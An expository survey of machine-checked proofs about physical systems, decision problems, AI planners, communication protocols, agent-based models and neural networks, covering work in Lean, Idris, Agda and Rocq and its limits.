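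Division by zero also matters in electronics. Zhang and Pong (2026), in *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory*, model a low-pass filter, which uses a resistor and a capacitor to let slow signals through and block fast ones. A capacitor's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, is 1/(jωC) at frequency ω and capacitance C, where j is the square root of −1. At ω = 0 the capacitor blocks all current, but Lean evaluates the formula as 1/0 = 0, the impedance of a perfect wire. Zhang and Pong avoid this with a type in which each value is either a finite impedance or an open circuit.

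They then derive the filter's response, 1/(1 + jωRC), from the laws for its two components, and prove that it approaches 1 at low frequencies and 0 at high ones. Their definition of "low-pass" requires only these two limits, so a circuit that strongly amplified some frequency in between would also qualify. The model assumes ideal components and nothing connected to the output. Zhang and Pong leave it to engineers to check whether a physical circuit matches the model.

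### Real numbers

A type checker can decide whether two natural numbers are equal, but no algorithm can do this for all real numbers. In a constructive setting, a real number is a program that approximates the number to any requested precision. For example, the results of `watch` for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on can serve as the decimal digits of a number. That number equals 0 only if the machine that `watch` simulates never halts, so a general test for equality would solve the halting problem. This is one reason Botta and Jansson use integer exponents. If the exponents were arbitrary real numbers, the type checker couldn't always decide whether two dimensions match.

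Mathlib's real numbers rely on classical logic, in which every number either equals 0 or doesn't, whether or not a program can find out which. This suits proofs, but a controller can't run a test like the one in `fill` on these numbers. It uses floating-point numbers instead, which keep about 16 significant digits and don't obey the laws of arithmetic exactly. Botta and Jansson have to assume laws such as c · t / c = t, but in floating-point arithmetic 3 · 0.1 / 3 gives 0.10000000000000002. If the type checker can also calculate with such numbers, one case like this is enough to prove 0 = 1 from the assumption.

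A safer approach is to prove the theorem about real numbers and treat rounding as a disturbance. Suppose each step of the tank's rule is off by at most e. From a state between −4 and 4, the next state is at most 0.8 · 4 + e = 3.2 + e from the target, so the interval stays invariant for any e up to 0.8. Rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁵, far below that limit. If a is exactly 1, the theorem by Mejari and colleagues still applies to real numbers, but the limit on e is 0, so tiny errors in the same direction can eventually carry x out of the interval.

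### Searching for certificates

Finding a Lyapunov function for a complicated system can take great ingenuity, but checking a proposed one only requires proving a few inequalities. So, as with termination measures, the search does not need to be reliable as long as a sound checker tests the result.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol propose certificates for 105 systems from the research literature and their own extensions. For safety problems, the certificate is a barrier function B, which is at least 0 at every possible starting state and negative at every unsafe one. If B increases wherever it equals 0, the system can't cross from the first region to the second. In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2):

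dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁
dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The controls u₁ and u₂ must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed the barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a controller that sets each u to −x/(1 + x²) for the corresponding x. The barrier is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the unsafe disc lies entirely outside it. This left four statements to prove:

- the controls respect their limits;
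- B is at least 0 at every starting state;
- B is negative throughout the unsafe disc;
- B increases at every point of the circle.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The last contains a cosine, which two of the solvers can't handle. A third needs bounds on the variables, which the problem doesn't have, and the fourth timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a Lean proof that B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and the kernel accepted it on the third attempt.

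When a proposal failed, the model received a counterexample or an error report and could try again, up to five times per system.

| Setup | Systems verified, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 57 |
| Lean only | 60 |
| solvers and Lean, first proposal only | 63 |
| solvers and Lean, with feedback | 81 |

Older tools could handle 51 of the systems and together had verified 19. Those tools had relaxed the conditions, for instance by ignoring a small region around the target, so only 11 of the results held when Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51, but not two that the older tools had verified.

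Solvers and Lean succeeded on different problems. Of the 81 certificates from the full setup, 41 involve only polynomials, and the solvers alone could confirm all 41. Lean confirmed 34 of the other 40, and the solvers confirmed 18 of them. Every certificate in this comparison had already passed some combination of the two, so these rates are weak evidence of how either would do on harder problems.

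Lean's kernel doesn't check every part of the guarantees. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that their conditions imply stability or safety, but solvers alone confirmed 253 of the 296 conditions for particular systems. For 52 of the 81 systems, no condition was sent to Lean. With 15 minutes per condition, Lean could prove every condition for 64 of the systems, so a developer who wants a kernel-checked proof can often get one.

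All the results assume that solutions exist for all time and that no random disturbances occur. The 24 remaining systems may still be safe.

### Systems with and without such models

Most physical models in proof languages come from textbooks. Besides the systems above, researchers have formalised a controller in Rocq that swings a pendulum upright, and parts of special relativity and optics in various provers. Zhang and Pong also list Lean work on chemical reactors that run at constant temperature. These systems have a few variables and undisputed equations. Much less of the physics of larger systems has been formalised. Zhang and Pong define circuits with two components in series, but leave arbitrary connections and transistors to future work. They couldn't base their definitions on electromagnetism because Lean's physics library doesn't yet cover enough of it.

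Climate models are notably absent, although a proof that the software is correct would be especially valuable there because nobody can test a climate policy before adopting it. Botta and Jansson spent more than ten years promoting typed functional programming to climate modellers and report that they convinced hardly any. They think one reason is that such languages lack distinctions that matter to physicists, such as the one between a length and a time, and require others that don't. Even a simple derivation from a 1961 ocean model became much longer in Idris than in the original paper.

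For many systems outside physics, there are no agreed equations to formalise. Botta and Jansson consider it unclear how to state, for economics or biology, even the principle that laws don't depend on units. A program that gives medical advice changes what its users believe and do, but no accepted equation gives a user's next state the way 0.8 · x gives the tank's. Without such an equation, nobody can state the inequality that a Lyapunov or barrier function must satisfy.

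## Agents as decision makers with proved policies

The rule xₖ₊₁ = 0.8 · xₖ describes a tank whose controller someone has already chosen. To find the best controller, a model has to separate the agent's choices from their effects and state what the agent is trying to achieve. Control theory has a standard form for this, the sequential decision problem, in which an agent makes a series of choices and collects a reward after each one. Botta, Jansson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions*, wrote this form as types in Idris and partly in Agda:

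```idris
State  : (t : ℕ) → Type
Ctrl   : (t : ℕ) → State t → Type
step   : (t : ℕ) → (x : State t) → Ctrl t x → M (State (S t))
reward : (t : ℕ) → (x : State t) → Ctrl t x → State (S t) → ℝ
```

`State t` contains the states that are possible at step t, and `Ctrl t x` contains the controls, or actions, available in state x at that step. For the tank, a state could be a level from 0 to 10, and a control could be an inflow that still fits. The transition function `step` returns the possible states at step t + 1 (written `S t`) in a container M, which can be a single state, a list of states, or a probability distribution if the agent also knows how likely each state is. M must be a monad, which means a program can put a single value into the container and merge a container of containers into one.

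The agent is a policy, a function from states to controls. If every action had only one possible result, a fixed list of actions would be enough. With several possible results, the best action at step 5 depends on the state at step 5, so the agent needs a rule that covers every state it might be in. The type doesn't restrict where the rule comes from, so even a trained network could serve as a policy if someone supplied the necessary proofs. Other agents appear only as part of the uncertainty in `step`.

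### Dead ends

An agent can make a legal move that leaves it with no legal move later. Botta and colleagues give the example of a walker on five columns, a to e, who moves ahead or one column sideways at each step. At step 3 only column e exists. A walker who starts in b can get there by moving right three times, but one who starts in a can't.

A state is viable for n steps if the agent can make n more moves from it. Every state is viable for 0 steps. A state is viable for n + 1 steps if some control leads only to states that are viable for n steps. A policy for a problem with n + 1 steps left then has this type:

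```idris
(x : State t) → Reachable x → Viable (S n) x → GoodCtrl t n x
```

The policy receives a state, a proof that the agent can get there from some starting state, and a proof that the state is viable. It returns a control and a proof that it doesn't lead to a dead end. Because of the reachability proof, the policy needs no rule for states that never occur. At step 4, for example, the walker can only be in d or e. If a user asks for an n-step policy from a state that is not viable for n steps, the program doesn't compile.

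The definition of viability ignores probabilities. Suppose that at every step the valve has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming and flooding the tank, whatever the agent does, and that a flooded tank has no controls. Then no state is viable for two steps, and the framework rejects the problem. Botta and colleagues recognise this weakness and leave open how to relax the definition.

### Backward induction on two steps

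Backward induction, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957, solves the last step first. A toy climate problem from Brede and Botta (2020), in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, is small enough to work by hand. The world is in a good or a bad state, and the agent chooses low or high emissions:

| State | Emissions | Possible next states, with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| good | low | good (3) |
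| good | high | good (2) or bad (0) |
| bad | low | good (3) or bad (1) |
| bad | high | bad (0) |

The agent wants the highest total reward in the worst case. With one step left, the value of a control is its smallest possible reward. With two steps left, each possible outcome is worth its reward plus the best value from the new state:

| Steps left | State | Low emissions | High emissions | Best |
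|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 3 | min(2, 0) = 0 | low, 3 |
| 1 | bad | min(3, 1) = 1 | 0 | low, 1 |
| 2 | good | 3 + 3 = 6 | min(2 + 3, 0 + 1) = 1 | low, 6 |
| 2 | bad | min(3 + 3, 1 + 1) = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | low, 2 |

The general program has two lines:

```idris
bi t Z     = Nil
bi t (S n) = let ps = bi (S t) n in optExt ps :: ps
```

Backward induction returns the empty list of policies for zero steps. For n + 1 steps, it first solves the last n steps to get the policies `ps`, then uses `optExt` to find the best policy to put in front of them.

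The proof that the result is optimal depends on Bellman's principle, which says that putting a best first policy p in front of an optimal sequence ps gives an optimal sequence. In the framework this is a theorem with a short proof. Take any other sequence, with first policy p′ and remaining policies ps′. Then

value of (p′, ps′) ≤ value of (p′, ps) ≤ value of (p, ps)

The left inequality holds because ps is optimal from every state that p′ could lead to. The right one holds because p is the best policy to put in front of ps. When outcomes are uncertain, the left inequality also requires a monotone measure. The measure is the function that combines the values of all possible outcomes into one number, such as the minimum above, and it is monotone if raising the value of some outcomes never lowers the result. Induction on the number of steps then shows that `bi` always returns an optimal sequence.

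Users supply the states, controls, transitions, rewards and measure, along with proofs that these meet the framework's conditions. They may postulate a condition instead of proving it, but the theorem then depends on that assumption. If every state has finitely many controls, the framework can compute viability, and `optExt` only compares the controls.

The proved program is slow. Jansson, Botta and Richter (2025) point out that backward induction needs an optimal control for every state at every step, and the two-line version recomputes the controls for later steps each time it uses them. With two controls and two possible outcomes for each, every extra step multiplies the work by at least four, so 20 steps take over a trillion evaluations. A version that stores its results in a table needs 40 entries for 20 steps and two states, but in 2017 it had no machine-checked proof. Botta and colleagues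 suggest comparing its results with the slow program's on small problems.

The user also has to fix the number of steps in advance. This excludes a controller that should run for years, and even noughts and crosses, which can end before the maximum of nine moves.

### A correct proof about the wrong quantity

In 2019, Nuria Brede and Nicola Botta gave an introduction to the framework at the Université catholique de Louvain. Marina Martínez Montero asked whether the value in the theorem was the same as the total reward a decision maker wants to maximise, and in general it wasn't.

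At each step, the framework's value function, `val`, adds the reward to the value of the remaining steps and applies the measure. Brede and Botta compared it with `val'`, which follows the definition of the goal directly. `val'` lists every possible course of events, adds up the rewards along each, and applies the measure once at the end. Control theory textbooks prove that the two functions agree when the measure is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The 2017 framework allowed any monotone measure, but nobody had proved that the two agree in this general case.

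In the toy problem, starting in the good state with high, low and high emissions in turn leads to five possible courses of events, with total rewards of 7, 5, 5, 3 and 1. If the measure is the plain sum, which is monotone, `val'` gives 21 and `val` gives 13. For example, the first reward of 2 belongs to two of the five courses of events, so `val'` counts it twice, while `val` counts it once.

The average, unlike the sum, is a natural measure when an agent has a list of possible outcomes without probabilities. Suppose the agent starts in the good state and chooses high emissions, then low. The possible totals are 5, 3 and 1, so `val'` gives 3. `val` first averages 3 and 1, the totals for the two paths through the bad state, and then averages the result with 5, which gives 3.5. If the only alternative to high emissions in the first step were a guaranteed total of 3.25, backward induction would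 choose high emissions, although the alternative is better by `val'`.

Both numbers are sensible. The 3.5 comes from treating each uncertain step as a fair coin toss, and the 3 comes from treating the three courses of events as equally likely. If the user specifies the probabilities, the two functions agree.

Brede and Botta proved in Idris that `val` and `val'` are equal for every problem whose measure meets three conditions:

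- **Certainty:** the measure of a single certain outcome is that outcome.
- **Nesting:** if an uncertain step leads to further uncertain steps, measuring each inner step and then the results gives the same number as merging all the outcomes and measuring once.
- **Addition:** adding a fixed reward to every outcome raises the measure by exactly that reward.

All the measures in the following table are monotone, so they could be used in the 2017 framework. The table assumes that every list of outcomes is non-empty, as the simplified 2020 framework also requires.

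| Measure | Certainty | Nesting | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst or best outcome | yes | yes | yes |
| expected value with explicit probabilities | yes | yes | yes |
| plain average of a list | yes | no | yes |
| sum | yes | yes | no |
| best outcome plus 1 | no | no | yes |
| number of outcomes | no | no | no |

Under these conditions, backward induction provably maximises the total reward that the user meant. Brede and Botta leave open whether the conditions are also necessary. They also write that each condition is independent of the others, but the measure they cite as failing only the certainty condition, "best outcome plus 1", fails the nesting condition too. For a single outcome of 1 inside two containers, merging the containers first gives 2, while measuring twice gives 3. Their claim about this measure is in the paper's prose, which Idris doesn't check.

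Idris correctly checked the 2017 proof that `bi` is optimal with respect to `val`, but `val` is itself part of the backward induction algorithm, so the theorem showed only that the program's output was optimal by the program's own scoring. This error is harder to notice than a missing permutation clause in a sorting specification, because `val` looks like the textbook formula. Stating the goal separately, in a form that is slow to compute but easy to understand, exposed the difference between the goal and `val`.

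### Climate decisions

The framework grew out of climate research. Papers in that field and in economics usually describe their models in a mixture of prose and mathematics. Ionescu and Jansson point out in *Dependently-typed programming in scientific computing* that these descriptions aren't precise enough to check whether the code implements the models correctly.

*The impact of uncertainty on optimal emission policies* (Botta, Jansson and Ionescu, 2018) applied the framework to a simplified emissions problem. Uncertainty about whether governments will carry out their decisions affected the best policy more than uncertainty about future technology or critical emission thresholds. The first kind of uncertainty favoured more cautious policies, so waiting for effective technology was no longer optimal. Uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold instead made early cuts less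 rewarding.

In a later study, Botta, Brede and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Under Uncertainty*, measure how much a decision matters by the difference in value between the best and the worst choice. Their model has eight states, which record whether a green transition has started, whether the economy is strong, and whether the world is committed to severe climate impacts. A decision to start the transition succeeds with a probability of 0.9. It then leads to a weak economy with a probability of 0.7 and to severe impacts with a probability of 0.1. From these and the model's other probabilities, one can calculate the chance of meeting two different goals after one step:

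| Goal | Start the transition | Delay it |
|---|---|---|
| avoid commitment to severe climate impacts | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| avoid both severe impacts and a weak economy | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The decision matters about equally for the two goals, with differences of 0.16 and 0.18, but the best choice for one goal is the opposite of the best choice for the other. Looking further ahead could change the second result, because in the model the risk from further delay rises after the first step.

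Botta, Brede and colleagues argue that formal proof is the only guarantee an adviser can give on climate policy, since nobody can test the advice empirically. Their measure is the expected value, so the problem that Brede and Botta found doesn't affect the study. But they calculate with floating-point numbers, for which the arithmetic laws behind the proof hold only approximately. More importantly, the proof covers only the step from the model to the best decision. The probabilities are assumptions, and the choice of goal is a value judgement. They acknowledge this and say they don't aim to recommend climate actions.

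### Checking the output of an AI planner

AI planners are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Most take their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. *Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) translates such plans into Agda.

In their example, taxis 1 to 3 and persons 1 to 3 start at the locations with the same numbers. Taxi 1 has to get to location 2, person 1 to location 3 and person 3 to location 1. A planner might return this plan:

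1. Taxi 3 takes person 3 from location 3 to location 1.
2. Taxi 1 drives empty from location 1 to location 2.
3. Taxi 3 takes person 1 from location 1 to location 3.

The statement that a plan leads from a starting world to a goal is an Agda type, with two rules for building a proof. The empty plan is valid if the current world already meets the goal. A longer plan is valid if the current world meets the preconditions of the first action and the remaining plan is valid from the world that action produces. Agda can build such a proof automatically for a concrete plan. If the third action came first, no proof would exist, because taxi 3 would not yet be at location 1.

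An earlier Agda proof by the same group shows that running a valid plan always ends in a world that meets the goal. As with termination measures, a language model could propose the plan. The theorem doesn't show that the plan is the best one. It also assumes that each action has exactly its listed effects, so the guarantee wouldn't hold if a road closed.

Planners restrict their input language to keep the search manageable. The basic version of PDDL doesn't let users define functions, because these could make the number of possible facts infinite. Hill and colleagues want to check three kinds of property outside the planner:

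- properties that PDDL can't express, such as a fair division of trips among drivers;
- properties that depend on information from the actual run, such as how much fuel a diversion used;
- properties that nearly every plan has anyway, so that including them would slow the search for little benefit.

Agda can express all of these in the type of the handler, the function that carries out an action. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020), an earlier paper from the group, suggested this for a robot's energy supply. The 2021 version for fuel is:

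```agda
∀ {n} → Action → World × Fuel (suc n) → World × Fuel n
```

The handler accepts an action only with at least one unit of fuel and returns one unit less. Fuel here means the taxi's fuel, not a step budget for a recursive function. With 3 units, the taxi plan runs to the end. With 2, the program stops before the last action and returns an error, with person 1 still waiting at location 1. The type guarantees that no action starts without fuel, but not that the plan will finish. Hill and colleagues leave the repair of failed plans to future work. They also assume that every action uses one unit, whereas a real taxi would have to measure its fuel.

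The fairness check applies once the drivers have made an average of ten trips each, and it ignores trips without a passenger. From then on, each gender's share of trips must be at least its share of drivers, minus a margin that the user sets. For one woman and two men, with a margin of a tenth, the woman must have at least 9 of the first 30 trips. The handler requires a proof that the check holds before it carries out an action.

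But the type doesn't connect the trip count to the trips. To keep the handler simpler, Hill and colleagues rely on a separate function to update the count correctly. If a mistake in that function left the count at zero, the total would never reach the threshold of 30, and every plan would pass the fairness check with a valid proof.

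## Interaction between agents

In the decision problems above, other agents appear only as part of the uncertainty in `step`. This doesn't work well for a buyer bargaining with a seller, because each one's next message depends on the other's last. The types first have to describe a program that sends a message, waits and reacts to the answer.

### Commands and responses

Hancock and Setzer, in *Interactive Programs in Dependent Type Theory*, describe the interface between a program and its surroundings with a type of commands and, for each command, a type of possible responses. For the tank, this looks as follows in Lean:

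```lean
inductive Command where
  | readLevel
  | addWater (units : Nat)

def Response : Command → Type
  | .readLevel  => Nat
  | .addWater _ => Unit

inductive Program (A : Type) where
  | done (result : A)
  | ask  (c : Command) (next : Response c → Program A)
```

A program either ends with a result or consists of a command and a function `next`, which returns the rest of the program for each possible response to that command. The response to `readLevel` is a number, while the response to `addWater` is only an acknowledgement. A runner outside the logic carries out the first command, passes the response to `next` and repeats the process with the program that `next` returns.

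This keeps type checking separate from the outside world. Setzer and Hancock point out in *Interactive Programs and Weakly Final Coalgebras in Dependent Type Theory* that the type checker evaluates expressions to compare types. If evaluating an expression could open a valve, compiling a program could open it too, and whether the program compiled might depend on what happened next.

Every `Program` in the Lean version ends after finitely many commands, provided each one gets a response. That suits a program that writes a file to disk. Editors and controllers may run indefinitely, so Setzer and Hancock use codata for them, as Turner did for streams.

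Dependent types let the available commands depend on a state, which each response can change. For example, a program can print only after it has switched the printer on, and it can use a network connection only if the response to opening it was "success". Session types apply the same idea to a channel between two programs.

### A sale as a type

A session type lists the messages on a channel in order, with the sender and the type of each. Brady (2017), in *Type-Driven Development of Concurrent Communicating Systems*, built a library for such protocols in Idris. In its notation, a simple sale could be:

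```idris
sale : Protocol ['Buyer, 'Seller] ()
sale = do 'Buyer  ==> 'Seller | String   -- item
          'Seller ==> 'Buyer  | Nat      -- price
          'Buyer  ==> 'Seller | Nat      -- payment
          'Seller ==> 'Buyer  | String   -- receipt
```

The library translates the protocol into a list of steps for each side. A buyer's program that follows its list is:

```idris
buyer : Client 'Buyer 'Seller sale
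buyer s = do chan <- connect s
             chan <- send "lamp" chan
             (price @@ chan) <- recv chan
             chan <- send price chan
             (receipt @@ chan) <- recv chan
             close chan
```

Each operation returns a new channel, whose type contains only the steps that remain. The compiler can therefore reject several kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Why the program does not compile |
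|---|---|
| the buyer pays before receiving the price | `send` needs a channel whose next step is to send |
| the buyer sends "forty" as the payment | the next message must be a number |
| the buyer closes the channel before the receipt arrives | `close` needs a channel with no steps left |
| the seller turns to the next buyer without sending a receipt | the seller's channel still has a step left |
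| the buyer pays a second time on the old channel | a program may use each channel value only once |

For the third mistake, in a similar program, Idris reports "End of channel used when Recv from 'S required".

The last rule needs more than dependent types. Brady shows this with a door handle whose type records whether the door is open. A program that keeps the open door's handle can close the door twice and still compile. Brady therefore uses uniqueness types, an experimental Idris extension that prevents a program from referring to a value more than once.

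### Conditions on earlier messages

The protocol above accepts a payment of 1 for a lamp that costs 40, because both are numbers. In a dependent session type, the type of a message can mention the value of an earlier one:

```idris
sale = do item  <- 'Buyer  ==> 'Seller | String
          price <- 'Seller ==> 'Buyer  | Nat
          'Buyer  ==> 'Seller | Exactly price
          'Seller ==> 'Buyer  | Literal item
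```

`Literal item` comes from Brady's library and contains only the string `item`. `Exactly price` is the equivalent for numbers. The buyer now has to pay the price, and the receipt has to name the item.

In Brady's main example, a server returns a client's string followed by its length. The type requires the server to return the same string but allows any number as the length, so a server that always sends 0 as the length also compiles.

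A condition on a message can also depend on a value that the sender doesn't know. De Muijnck-Hughes et al. (2019) give the example of a third participant, Charlie, who has to send Alice a message whose type depends on a value Charlie has never seen. They conclude that a protocol language has to rule out such dependencies.

The specification of a broker that buys from one party and sells to another must relate the messages on two channels. Kavanagh and Pientka (2024), in *Message-Observing Sessions*, designed a language called Most that can express such conditions. In their simplest example, a process receives "left" or "right" on channel a and should send the same word on channel b. An ordinary session type also accepts a process that swaps the two words. In Most, the type of b depends on the message observed on a, so the swap does not type-check. A version for sequences of bits would prevent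 a broker from changing a price before passing it to the buyer. Kavanagh and Pientka prove that well-typed processes produce only the message sequences that their types permit.

### Conformance, deadlock and completion

Two programs can follow their protocol and still never finish. Conformance means that every message has the right type and comes in the right order. This is a safety property, so it does not guarantee that the next message will come.

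Two programs can deadlock even if both follow their protocols. Suppose a seller and a bank share two channels. The seller waits for a confirmation on one before sending an invoice on the other, while the bank waits for the invoice before sending the confirmation. Each program follows the protocol on both channels, but both wait forever. A common way to prevent this is to require that the channels between programs form no cycles, so that two programs share at most one channel.

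Some ways of comparing a program with its specification don't detect an agent that never responds. *Trace and Stable Failures Semantics for CSP-Agda* (Igried and Setzer, 2017) formalises CSP, an established notation for communicating processes. The simplest method in CSP compares traces, the sequences of events that can occur. A seller that never answers passes, because it does nothing that the specification forbids. The stable failures method also records which events a process can refuse once it has no internal steps left, so it detects the silent seller. The paper's Agda proofs cover general laws of CSP, such as that the order of two alternatives doesn't matter for traces, but not particular systems.

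An interaction without deadlock may still never finish. Suppose the seller answers each offer with "accept" or "counter-offer", and the two repeat this until the seller accepts. They may haggle forever. *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* (Ciccone, 2022) studies fair termination, which means that a session can always still reach a successful end and does reach it under a fairness assumption. The assumption excludes runs that could always still end successfully but never do.

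The usual rules for session types let a program use only some of the choices its type offers, so they accept a seller that always makes a counter-offer, even though a negotiation with that seller can never end. Ciccone's type systems use a stricter relation, fair subtyping, which preserves termination. They also cover programs with several sessions, where the argument that one session ends assumes that the others do. The Agda part of the thesis covers the session types, while the proofs about whole processes are on paper.

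The fairness assumption is plausible for a seller who accepts each offer with a probability of 10%. Such a negotiation ends with probability 1, although about 12% of negotiations last more than 20 rounds. If the seller instead accepts with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, half of the negotiations never end, even though acceptance is possible in every round.

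| Property | Example of a failure | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| conformance | payment before the price | both programs are type-checked, and neither reuses an old channel |
| freedom from deadlock | seller and bank wait for each other | also a restriction on how channels connect the programs |
| completion | endless haggling | also fairness, and that the other sessions end |

The last two also assume that the programs keep running and that the network delivers every message.

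### A partner that nobody has type-checked

The buyer may be a program in another language or a person at a keyboard. The seller then receives text, and no compiler has checked that it is a valid payment. The seller has to test it on arrival, much as `fill` tests a sensor reading:

```lean
def accept (price : Nat) (text : String) :
    Option { paid : Nat // paid = price } :=
  match text.toNat? with
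  | some paid => if ok : paid = price then some ⟨paid, ok⟩ else none
  | none      => none
```

If the price is 40, the text "40" produces a payment with a proof attached, while "41" and "forty" produce `none`. *Foundations of dependent interoperability* describes the same kind of check between dependently typed and simply typed code. For example, a function that removes the first item of a non-empty list has to raise an error if simply typed code passes it an empty one. If the partner supplies a function instead of a number, the program has to check the result of every call.

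If the rest of the seller's program requires the output of `accept`, the seller provably never ships a lamp before receiving a message with the right amount, whatever the buyer does. But the seller can test only conditions on values it knows, so it could not check, for instance, that an offer is within the buyer's budget. The test also can't show that any money has moved.

Completion and freedom from deadlock depend on the partner, so the seller loses both guarantees. As with the calls in `runAgent`, each reply needs a time limit. A designer can add "no reply in time" to the possible responses, which forces the program to include a case for silence. The seller can then give up and serve someone else, but the sale remains incomplete. A buyer who pays and gets no receipt faces a harder problem, because the buyer cannot tell whether the payment or the receipt went missing.

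The protocol may be wrong even when both agents are type-checked. *Increasing confidence in dependently typed programs* (2026), a thesis from the University of St Andrews, reports subtle bugs in dependently typed models of even small stateful systems. It therefore combines type checking with tests on random inputs.

### Economies and epidemics

Agent-based models simulate many individuals who follow their own rules. *Time in discrete agent-based models of socio-economic systems* (Botta, Mandel and Ionescu, 2010) describes a general framework for such models, written in Haskell. Each agent has an identity, a state, a list of outgoing messages and a function that updates the state when messages arrive. In a barter economy, a message could be a binding offer of 1.2 units of water for 0.3 units of wine. At each step, the program delivers all messages and then updates every agent.

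The delivery code should ensure that agent i receives a message from agent j exactly when j has sent it to i. Botta and colleagues wrote this specification as a formula alongside the program, because Haskell can't express it. In Agda or Idris, it would be a type, and proving it would reveal the hidden assumption that no two agents share an identity. The code looks up each sender by identity, so if two agents share one, it delivers the first agent's messages twice and the second agent's never.

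Some statements about a whole economy are easy to prove. If one agent has a units of water, another has b, and the first gives q units to the second, the total stays the same:

```lean
example (a b q : Nat) (h : q ≤ a) :
    (a - q) + (b + q) = a + b := by omega
```

The hypothesis `h` is necessary because without it, an agent with 1 unit could give away 2 and be left with 0, which would create a unit of water. By induction, the total stays constant over any number of trades between any number of agents. But this result doesn't show whether prices settle or whether anyone is better off. Even a theorem about the first ten steps might establish little about time, since one agent's step can represent a year of consumption and another's a quick reply to an offer. Botta and colleagues add that no general theory connects the agents in such models to observations, so the models can't predict a society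 the way weather models predict the weather.

In the SIR model of an epidemic, each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. *Investigating the use of pure functional programming for agent-based simulation* (Thaler, 2020) describes Haskell simulations of this model and of Sugarscape, a well-known model of an artificial society. In *Specification testing of agent-based simulation using property-based testing*, Thaler and Peer-Olaf Siebers (2020) tested the SIR simulation on automatically generated random inputs. They checked the behaviour of individual agents, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and invariants of the whole model. They report that such tests can cover as much as thousands of hand-written ones within seconds.

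Thaler argues that random tests suit models that are themselves random. Haskell couldn't check proofs of these properties, but a dependently typed language would remove only part of the difficulty. It would allow simple proofs by induction that the population stays constant and that the number of recovered people never falls. Theorems about the course of an epidemic are harder to prove. If people recover at a constant rate and each case leads to two others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person dies out early in about half of all runs. A theorem about the typical outcome therefore has to cover the probabilities of all possible runs. For a town of 1,000 people, each with their own contacts, the model has 3^1000 states, a number with 478 digits.

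Random tests avoid this problem but have limited precision. If the probability of infection should be 5%, a correct program produces about 500 infections in 10,000 trials, and a test that accepts 435 to 565 will almost always pass it. The same test will also usually pass a program in which the probability is 5.2%.

### What agents know

A buyer who knows the seller has to sell today will offer less, and a seller who knows that the buyer knows this will expect a lower offer. Baston formalised such reasoning in Agda, using possible worlds. An agent knows a statement if it holds in every world the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. If the buyer can't tell whether the seller's lowest price is 30 or 35, the buyer knows that the price is below 40 but not that it is below 33.

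Baston also defined knowledge by rules, rather than by which worlds an agent can distinguish, and proved the two definitions equivalent. The rules describe an ideal reasoner, which knows every logical consequence of what it knows and knows what it does and doesn't know. Everything it knows is also true, a rule that Löb's theorem excludes if "knows" means "can prove in its own logic".

A statement is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Baston's definition, a proof that φ is common knowledge has two parts:

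- a proof that everyone knows φ;
- a proof that "everyone knows φ" is common knowledge.

The second part again has two parts, so the proof is infinite. Agda accepts it as codata because each step delivers one more level.

A puzzle shows why every level matters. Three blue-eyed logicians live on an island. They can't communicate, and none of them knows their own eye colour. Anyone who works it out leaves on that night's ferry. A visitor announces that at least one person has blue eyes, which everyone can already see, and on the third night all three leave. A single blue-eyed logician would see no other blue eyes and leave on the first night. If there were two, each would see the other stay that night, conclude that their own eyes were blue, and leave on the second. With three, the same reasoning takes one more night. Before the announcement, everyone knew that everyone knew that someone had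 blue eyes, but the next level was missing.

Baston proved in Agda that the infinite definition of common knowledge agrees with the endless list of levels and with the usual possible-worlds definition. These theorems hold for any non-empty population. However, they describe knowledge at a single moment, and only the informal discussion of the puzzle covers how an announcement changes it.

Baston also began to formalise coalition logic, which concerns what a group can bring about whatever the others do. In the sale, the buyer and the seller together can complete the deal, and either of them alone can prevent it. The seller's guarantee never to ship before a valid payment message arrives is also of this kind, because it holds whatever the buyer does. One can define a group's power by listing everyone's possible actions or by specifying directly which outcomes each group can force. Baston outlined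 a proof that the two definitions are equivalent, but the thesis contains no complete Agda version.

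## Neural networks inside a proved system

The proofs so far follow the structure of the programs. The proof about `place`, for instance, treats an empty list and a longer list separately because the program does. A neural network has almost no structure of this kind. It is a long calculation, and training adjusts its constants, the weights, until the outputs fit the data. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and one more constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

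In the model of the car in a crosswind, a lemma can mention the car's position or velocity. But nobody knows what the total in unit 47 of a trained controller represents, so there is no obvious lemma to state about it. Daggitt and colleagues give this as a reason why networks are hard to verify by step-by-step proof. Another reason is size. PyTorch, widely used software for building networks, has about 3,500 operations, but earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle and the industrial prover Imandra supported only three, and type checking scaled badly. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) put the largest network that had been verified entirely inside a proof assistant at a few hundred units.

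### How a solver bounds a network

Specialised solvers can handle larger networks because they work with bounds. Take a network with one input x and two units:

```
a = max(x, 0)
b = max(−x, 0)
y = a + b
```

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the solver has to prove that y never exceeds 1. It could check every combination of units that are on (positive) or off, which makes four cases here. But each of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has 300 units, which makes 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations.

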